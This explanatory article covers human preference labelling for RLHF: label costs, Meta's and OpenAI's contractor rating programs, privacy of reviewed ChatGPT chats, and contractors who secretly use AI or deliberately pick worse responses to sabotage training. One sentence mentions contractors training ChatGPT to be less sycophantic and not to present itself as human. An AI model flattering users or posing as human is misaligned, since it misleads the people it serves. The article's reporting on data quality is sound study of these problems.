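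Discarding data raises the effective price of the labels a buyer keeps. If the six batches are equal in size and the buyer discards the first two, each remaining label costs 50% more than the contract price. A buyer whose training system isn't ready can lose much more, because it can't tell the vendor what to fix and the responses become outdated as the model changes. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

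### What a label costs

Lambert calls human data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and he gives no price per label. A rough minimum follows from wages. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, the median wage was $15 an hour. CH-Wang's annotators needed 419 seconds to compare two long responses, which at that wage would cost

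$$\frac{419}{3600} \times \$15 \approx \$1.75$$

An easy ten-second comparison would cost about 4 cents. These figures leave out recruitment, training, quality checks and the vendor's profit. Specialists such as doctors or programmers earn more.

Geng and colleagues estimated that having GPT-4o rate the responses for Tülu 3 in 2024 cost about 4 cents per prompt. A long human comparison therefore cost over 40 times as much in wages alone, while a ten-second one cost about the same as the model's ratings. These ratios are only a rough guide today, because the price of a model's judgment depends on which model a developer uses and how long it reasons.

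### Paid judgments of users' conversations

Companies can also combine the two sources by paying annotators to judge responses to real users' prompts. Meta selects conversations from its products so that at least 10% are opening exchanges and no single chatbot character accounts for more than 3%. Annotators read a conversation and compare possible replies, or chat with a character themselves and judge it after each turn. Some mildly provoke the character to see whether it stays in its role, and rewrite the reply if both possible replies fail. Meta discards pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis.

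*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, describes a similar program at OpenAI. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations. They first summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several responses. The rating scale has seven points, according to *ChatGPT-Daten* (ctsd, 2026), a German consultancy's summary of the reporting. According to one guide, responses should show an understanding of the user's intent, help accurately, and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human.

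Writing a summary first makes contractors commit to a reading of the prompt before they judge the responses. This could reduce the disagreements that Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced to ambiguous prompts in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since people may reward flattery of themselves. Contractors have no personal stake in the conversation, so they have less reason to enjoy praise meant for the user. But they can only guess what the user needed, and may not know whether the advice worked.

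### Privacy

Contractors don't see usernames, but a panel above the prompt sometimes summarizes what the user has previously asked ChatGPT about and where the user may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. OpenAI runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which removes personal information, but the company acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. Its guide tells contractors to report them.

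Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Project Lily* that nobody broke into anything and that human review is a standard part of training. The dispute is about whether users knew that people may read their chats. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users this. OpenAI didn't answer at first but pointed to a help page after the article appeared, according to The Next Web's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Anthropic also has people review chats from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and says it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

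The Next Web argues that European law required OpenAI to inform users when it collected their conversations, whether or not a contractor could identify them. The argument relies on a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a different case. That ruling makes anonymization a weak defense for failing to inform people, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's help page gave users enough notice. In the United States, two ChatGPT users have proposed a class action over the reviews, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

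### Annotators who use AI or choose badly on purpose

Developers pay for human judgments partly to avoid the biases of judge models. A contractor who secretly asks a chatbot for the answer brings those biases back, while the developer still pays for human work. These labels can also mislead the developer if it uses them to check its judge models, because a judge will seem to agree with people when it is partly agreeing with another model.

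*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports accounts from contractors on OpenAI projects of dismissals for using AI to do the work. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

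According to an internal document, reviewers of contractors' work may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not explain their suspicions to contractors, who could then hide their use of AI better. Reviewers may not use AI themselves either, even for grammar or translation.

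Human checkers make mistakes too, though their real error rates are unknown. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and checkers catch 80 of them but wrongly suspect 5% of the other 900. They would accuse 125 people, 45 of whom had followed the rules. A contractor who isn't told the reason for the suspicion will find it hard to disprove.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox of choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response to sabotage training. One such person has little effect on a large dataset. If honest annotators pick the better response 75% of the time and 2% of annotators reverse their choices, the overall rate falls only to

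$$0.98 \times 0.75 + 0.02 \times 0.25 = 0.74$$

The risk is greater in a specialized subject with few annotators, especially if each pair gets a single judgment. Including some pairs with an obvious answer would expose random and reversed choices, but not annotators who copy a good model's answers.

The leaked documents are good evidence of what contractors were told to do and what they saw on their screens, but not of how closely they followed the instructions or how much their ratings changed ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed the use of its privacy filter. The interviews show that some contractors used AI and that at least one claims to have sabotaged the work, but the four contractors interviewed for the second article are too few to estimate how common either is. People who contact a reporter may also be unhappier than their colleagues, although they have little reason to invent misconduct of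 their own.

### Pay and time pressure

In the union survey, two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. A worker paid $15 an hour for the median 29 hours a week would average $11.76 an hour if eight unpaid hours of waiting were counted. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

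Some of the complaints bear directly on data quality. Among workers who had a target time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. As many as 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and workers also complained about unclear evaluation metrics. In Xing's model of limited attention, such conditions would make each label far less informative.

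The respondents did many kinds of data work, including rating search results, so the figures don't describe preference annotators specifically. The survey comes from organizations that campaign for these workers. It didn't measure how accurate their judgments were or whether more time would change them. A vendor could test the effect of time cheaply by randomly assigning annotators short or long limits for the same pairs, then comparing their choices with those of experts.
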